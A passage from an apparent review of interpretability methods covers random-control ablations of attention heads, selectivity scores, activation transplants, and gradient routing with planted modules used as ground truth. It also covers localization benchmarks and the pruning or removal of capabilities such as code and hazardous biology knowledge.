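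Random sets varied much less on the necessity score. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched random sets for each of the two best rankings. The random scores averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.007, while the selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, 17 to 19 standard deviations higher. Almost any single draw would have led to the right conclusion here, but measuring the spread required repeated draws.

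The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2 with one draw and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 draws, which is just low enough to be significant in a single test. But Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 rankings, and their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. After this correction, 20 draws could not have produced a significant result, and even 250 only just sufficed, with a corrected p-value of 0.048.

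A single random draw is also hard to interpret when selected and random heads perform about equally. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed heads to stop models from being misled by labels inserted into images. On the easy and medium versions of a 3,166-question test, removing the selected heads worked about as well as removing one random set from the same layers, with differences of at most five correct answers. On the hard version, removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than removing the random set (0.9 percentage points). The paper states that it made only one random draw, and it does not claim that the selected heads are better in this experiment.

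### What to match

A random set should resemble the selected one in every respect that could affect damage, except the one under test.

| Matched on | Explanation that matching rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The selected set is larger | Type, layer and size of contribution |
| Type | Some kinds of component do more damage than others | Layer and size of contribution |
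| Layer | Some layers are critical for everything | Size of contribution |
| Activity or output size | The selected components contribute more to the stream | Whether the contribution matters to the task |
| Overall disruption | The selected set does more damage of every kind | Which tasks suffer most |

Matching random controls on number alone can be misleading, as Roll and colleagues' study of artificial aphasia shows. They zeroed the key matrices, which help determine where heads attend, in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model, and compared this with zeroing the same number of weights at random. Zeroing the key matrices shortened the model's responses by 89%, while the random lesions barely changed their length. Zeroing the gate matrices in the MLP blocks shortened responses by 96%, while the random lesions made them about a third longer.

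This difference is large, but the two kinds of lesion differ in more than location. Removing a whole matrix eliminates its function, while scattered zeros may leave many matrices partly working. The result also depends on the measure. The random lesions look slightly more damaging when measured by the share of responses with at least one symptom of aphasia, which was 80% after the key lesion and 83% after its random controls, and 90% after the gate lesion and 97% after its controls. Response length is more informative here, because a response consisting of a single punctuation mark has little room for symptoms.

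*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used random controls that matched the selected heads in number but not in layer. It put all the heads in five random orders and removed progressively more heads from the top of each. If the selected heads are mostly in early layers, this control cannot separate their role from the general importance of those layers. The points along each random curve are also not independent, because a critical head, once removed, is missing from every later point. The control therefore has only five independent samples, however many points each curve has.

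Matching on layer is a limited control when the selected heads are concentrated in one layer. OLMo's five successor heads are all in the first layer, which has 16 heads, so every random set comes from the remaining 11. Two such sets share more than two heads on average. Xu concludes that random heads from such a critical layer are not a tight control, and the test can easily miss heads that are special.

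Activity is harder to match because it can be defined in many ways. *ObserverBench* (2026) selected eight heads by their attention and by the damage from removing each one, then paired each with a head from the same layer that had a similar output size. Each head and its partner also shared keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can attend to and what it copies. The paper chose the partners without looking at the damage from removing them, because using that information would have been another form of circular analysis. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing their partners.

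Kadir and Sonntag matched control heads to the selected heads on both layer and attention to the image. Their necessity results held, so high attention to images does not fully explain why the selected heads matter. On steering, four rankings beat all 20 of these controls, although none had beaten the controls matched on layer alone. A researcher who tries several kinds of control and reports the most favorable one adds another round of selection, so researchers should choose the control before seeing the results.

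### Beating random heads

If removing the selected heads damages the target more than removing random heads does, this shows only that the selected heads are important to the target, which is why Huang also compared selectivity scores. But the selected heads can also score higher on selectivity than random heads just because they are important. Suppose arithmetic is fragile, so that removing any heads does 25% more damage to arithmetic than to ordinary text.

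| Heads removed | Damage on arithmetic | Damage on ordinary text | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Five random heads | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Enough random heads to do equal damage to ordinary text | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The selected heads have 25 times the selectivity of five random heads, but only because they do 25 times as much damage to everything. The last row removes this advantage by adding random heads until the damage to the control is equal.

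Huang's averages suggest that this matters in practice. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads did 1.5 times as much damage to copying as to addition, and random heads did 1.6 times as much. By this ratio, the selected heads are no more selective than random ones. In DistilGPT2, the ratios are 6.2 for the selected heads and 1.4 for random ones, so importance alone is much less likely to explain the selected heads' selectivity.

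Roll and colleagues paired attention lesions with MLP-block lesions in the same layer that changed the model's next-token predictions by nearly the same amount, then compared how often each symptom occurred. Across 96 pairs, the median distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 28.3 percentage points, which suggests that the lesions differ in kind and not just in severity.

The distance between two lesions' effects can never be negative, so noise alone will make it greater than zero, especially with only 20 prompts per lesion. In a separate check, Roll and colleagues repeatedly zeroed a random 75% of a component's weights. Two such lesions to the same component differed by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 points between a lesion to an attention component and one to an MLP component. Most of a distance like this can therefore come from which weights the experimenter happened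 to remove, so a matched comparison needs repeated draws on both sides.

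## Evidence other than damage

Random controls can show that a set of heads is unusually important to a task, but not what the heads do. Removing a head that adds two numbers could do the same damage as removing one that only keeps the numbers available for later layers. To tell these apart, experimenters can copy a head's activity into the network's run on another prompt. They can also test a search method on a network in which they planted the specialized parts.

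### Moving a computation to another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke took heads that had scored well on selectivity and tested what information they carry. The initial screen covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and six families of questions: arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and facts. Quirke judged the top five heads cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. In two others, removing the heads also did wider damage, and the remaining three failed.

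One follow-up test restores a head's activity within the same prompt. Quirke set the head to zero throughout, then put its normal activity back, either only where the model reads the question or only where it produces the answer:

recovery = (damage from full removal − damage left after restoring) / damage from full removal

Damaging a head shows when the model needs it. A harder test copies the head's activity from a source prompt into a target prompt that calls for a different operation. For example, the source prompt might be "What time is it two hours after 5:00?" and the target prompt "What time is it two hours before 5:00?" If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its activity should shift the model's answer from 3:00 toward 7:00.

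Qwen's heads for clock times looked like ideal candidates for domain-specific components. Removing the top five did 1.875 nats of damage to clock-time questions and 0.486 to the worst-hit other family, and the difference gives a selectivity of 1.389. Restoring the top head's activity in the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it in the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, which is when the model would have to select addition or subtraction.

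Copying the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, making it 3.4 times as probable. Quirke also ran a control in which the source and target called for the same operation and differed only on the surface. Copying raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats there, so the first increase does not show that the head transferred addition. Other answers also became more probable, including ones in the wrong format. The head seems to carry general information about the source prompt, which fits its position in the first layer. A head there receives no results from earlier layers and can pass on little more than which words and numbers are present.

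In other cases, the transplant had almost no effect.

| Heads | Damage repaired by restoring activity in the question | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times, top head | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits, third head | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, third head | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates, top head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates, top five | 98% | −0.006 |

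Qwen's top arithmetic head probably supports the output rather than choosing the operation, because restoring its activity in the answer repaired all of the damage, while restoring it in the question repaired 2%. The evidence that it is specific to arithmetic is also weak. The top five arithmetic heads had passed the screen with 0.364 nats of damage to arithmetic and 0.051 to the worst-hit other family. But the selectivity disappeared when Quirke counted exact answers on a larger set of questions, where ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by 10.0 points on the worst-hit control, mostly because of clock times.

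### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A failed transplant is informative only if the same method would have worked on a head that did carry an operation. One of Quirke's two positive controls used a function vector, which is an average of a model's activity over worked examples of a task. Adding the vector to Qwen's activity raised the success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transplants all had to override an explicit request, so this control doesn't show that they could have succeeded.

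The other control was a two-layer transformer that adds and subtracts single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. Quirke trained it from three random starts, and one of the resulting networks represented the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. Changing that representation switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the most effective control change of the same size. This shows that an override can work, but in a tiny network and on the residual stream rather than on the output of a single head. The other two networks formed no strong signal of this kind, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

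The full set of transfer tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and most of the head results have no confidence intervals. Several heads and MLP blocks could jointly hold an operation, which these transplants would miss.

Quirke got a firmer negative result for one direction in Qwen's residual stream, which separates addition from subtraction inside problems such as (a + b) × c. Adding this direction to the stream never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts to turn addition into subtraction and 32 to do the reverse. This puts the true success rate for each below about 11% with 95% confidence. However, the change barely affected the model in one of the two sets of attempts, so only the other set provides much evidence.

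Quirke's experiments show that a head can rank first in a set with a selectivity of 1.389 nats, contain easily readable information and pass the repair test, yet still not transfer the operation to a new prompt. A high score identifies a head that the model needs for clock-time questions, but that head may only hold a good record of the question. The experiments don't show that these models lack a movable representation of "add" or "subtract".

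### Training a network with known specialized parts

Ordinary training provides no known answer to check a metric against, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will specialize. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to decide this beforehand. During training, the gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on an example. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient so that examples from a chosen domain change only a chosen region of the network.

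In one experiment, researchers trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then removed these 640 neurons and measured the loss on hazardous biology text and on general web text. Next, they trained the model for 32 steps on general text, retrained it on two biology examples, and measured both losses again. The table gives the damage in nats.

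| Text | Right after removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |
| Biology minus general | −0.252 | 0.150 |

Right after removal, the region has negative selectivity for virology, the subject that the experimenters had confined to it. A search that ranked regions by target damage minus control damage would have rejected it. The rest of the network had always worked with these neurons present, so removing them probably disrupted everything. Gradient routing kept the learning from virology tokens inside the region, but training on general text could also change the region.

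The later contrast of 0.150 nats is better evidence of specialization, but retraining on general text would favor general text no matter which neurons were removed. Removing 640 random neurons and retraining in the same way would show how much of the contrast comes from the planted region.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the training so that the network also learns to work without the reserved part, a method they call selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

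| Training text | Reserved part during the run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved part only |
| Labeled as another subject | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

Removing the reserved part left the model about as good on general topics as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. The model with the part removed had a higher loss on biology than a model trained without the biology articles. The second comparison matters because filtering out biology articles leaves in some biology that appears in articles on other subjects.

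Shilov and colleagues also guarded against an inflated damage score. An ablation can sharply raise the loss on biology text by making every biology term improbable, without removing much knowledge of biology. They therefore fitted a correction to the overall probability of each token before measuring the loss. The same correction would help in ordinary selectivity experiments when the target domain has its own vocabulary, as another language does.

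### How much damage should a perfect module do?

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small extra MLP module to every layer for each domain they may later want to remove. Text from that domain always updates its module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. They compare removing a module with training a separate model that never saw the domain, using a measure they call the compute ratio:

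compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach this loss / training the ordinary model actually had

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the domain as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. In an experiment with children's stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.61. A model trained without such stories reached 0.65, because predicting them mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

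Removing even a perfectly specialized module should therefore do limited damage. The model trained without data from the domain shows roughly where the limit lies, and much greater damage suggests that the ablation has disrupted the network or removed general abilities too. Selectivity experiments on ordinary models lack this reference point because training a second model for every domain is expensive.

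Domain boundaries in training data are rarely perfect, but the planted parts seem to work despite this. When half of the training text in Roland and colleagues' main experiment had no labels, removing modules left an average ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, against 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. The likely reason is that once a region has begun to specialize, the model also uses it for unlabeled examples from the same domain, and those examples mostly update that region. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

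### Searching for planted neurons

The main experiments in these studies remove parts whose location the experimenters already know, so they do not test whether a selectivity search would find those parts. A simple test, in principle, would be to have someone rank every head and neuron in the trained network by selectivity without knowing which were reserved, then count how many of the reserved ones rank at the top.

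In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran a similar test for single sentences. They used sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how well several methods could find those neurons. The table shows the percentage that each method found when it selected 1% of all neurons. A dash means no result.

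| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons one at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Size of each neuron's contribution | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Learned mask | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Measuring damage one neuron at a time beats chance in every model tested but misses most of the planted neurons. The learned mask does best. It is optimized to select a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the sentence, so it evaluates neurons together, much as Nam and colleagues' gates do for heads. When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons, one-at-a-time removal found 54.1% of them in GPT-2 small and 14.3% in GPT-2 XL. Damage scores evidently work better when the sentence is stored in fewer neurons.

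The benchmark's answer key is imperfect because some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the memorized sentence. None of these methods subtracts a control, such as the damage to other sentences. Running the benchmark with and without that subtraction would directly test whether selectivity identifies the trained neurons better than damage alone.

Chang and colleagues' other benchmark does include a control. They took passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training and removed the 0.5% of neurons that each method linked to a passage. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that passage and, as the control, on other memorized passages.

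| Model | Method | Target damage | Control damage | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Learned mask | 57.1 | 4.8 | 52.3 | 11.9 |
| | Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 37.4 | 12.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Learned mask | 53.2 | 10.5 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| | Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 2.1 | 28.2 | 14.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Learned mask | 57.7 | 14.7 | 43.0 | 3.9 |
| | Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 27.4 | 6.6 |

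The difference ranks the learned mask above integrated gradients in all three models, while the ratio ranks integrated gradients higher. The mask also found three to seven times as many of the planted neurons as integrated gradients did, which is consistent with the ranking by difference. This is only weak support for preferring differences, because the planted sentences and the memorized passages are different tasks. With 0.1% of neurons removed, the ratio also ranks the mask higher in two of the three models.

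In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons found for one mailing address also hurt the recall of other addresses. This control damage does not necessarily mean that the search failed. The model may well use some of the same neurons for all the addresses, in which case no method could find neurons for one address alone.

### Deleting a capability

Pochinkov and Schoots chose which neurons to prune using their ratio of activities, which is computed without measuring damage. They removed 2% of the neurons, recomputed the ratios in case backups had become active, and repeated. In their largest OPT model, pruning that multiplied perplexity on code by 64 only doubled perplexity on general text, a rise in loss of 4.2 nats against 0.7. Removing 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 18.0 to 18.5.

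Results like these validate the score for a set of neurons, since removing the set has the intended unequal effect, but not the ranking of each neuron within it. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the score may have identified the wrong neurons or the model may have no separable ones. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if the languages share neurons.

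How a model was trained may also matter. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drops on code and general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia 1.4B, it was about 46 points for both. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the difference comes from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. OPT's developers used dropout, while Pythia's did not.

They did not test whether the pruned models could quickly relearn to code. Cloud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues in which models relearned a pruned concept very quickly. Fast relearning suggests that the score found the neurons the model was relying on, but that much of the knowledge remained elsewhere. Finding those neurons would be enough to explain how the model writes code, but pruning them would not keep a dangerous ability from someone who can retrain the model.

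Planted parts do much better on this test. Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on biology and counted the training steps each needed to match an ordinary model.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Retraining a finished model to scramble its knowledge (RMU) | 50 |
| Leaving biology articles out of the training data | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
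| Selective gradient masking, then removing the reserved part | 350 |

After the reserved part was removed, the model took as long to relearn biology as a model with almost no exposure to biology took to learn it, which means little knowledge of biology can have remained outside that part.

Knowledge that a model already has is harder to confine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving hazardous knowledge from a trained model into removable experts. When its developers used gradient masking alone and then removed the experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, where guessing gives about 25%. Masking keeps new learning out of the original experts but does not erase the knowledge already stored in them. A planted region can therefore serve as ground truth for selectivity scores only if the model first learned the subject there, as it does when masking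 starts at the beginning of training.

### Editing a fact

The best place to edit a model's weights to correct a fact, rather than delete it, need not be where causal tracing locates the fact. Causal tracing scrambles the model's representation of a sentence's subject, then restores the model's internal activity one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. In earlier work, the results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact could be changed by editing weights outside the locations such methods identify.

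The same gap that affects causal tracing could also affect selectivity scores and any other method of localization. An edit can write a new answer at many points between the question and the output, including points that play little part in recalling the old one. Whether an edit at a high-scoring component succeeds is therefore poor evidence about whether the score was right. Ablation gives an experimenter much less freedom. As Chang and colleagues argue, switching neurons off can erase a passage only if they are the right neurons, while an edit guided by gradients can succeed almost anywhere. A better way to choose where to edit is to compare edits directly at several sites, including some with low scores.
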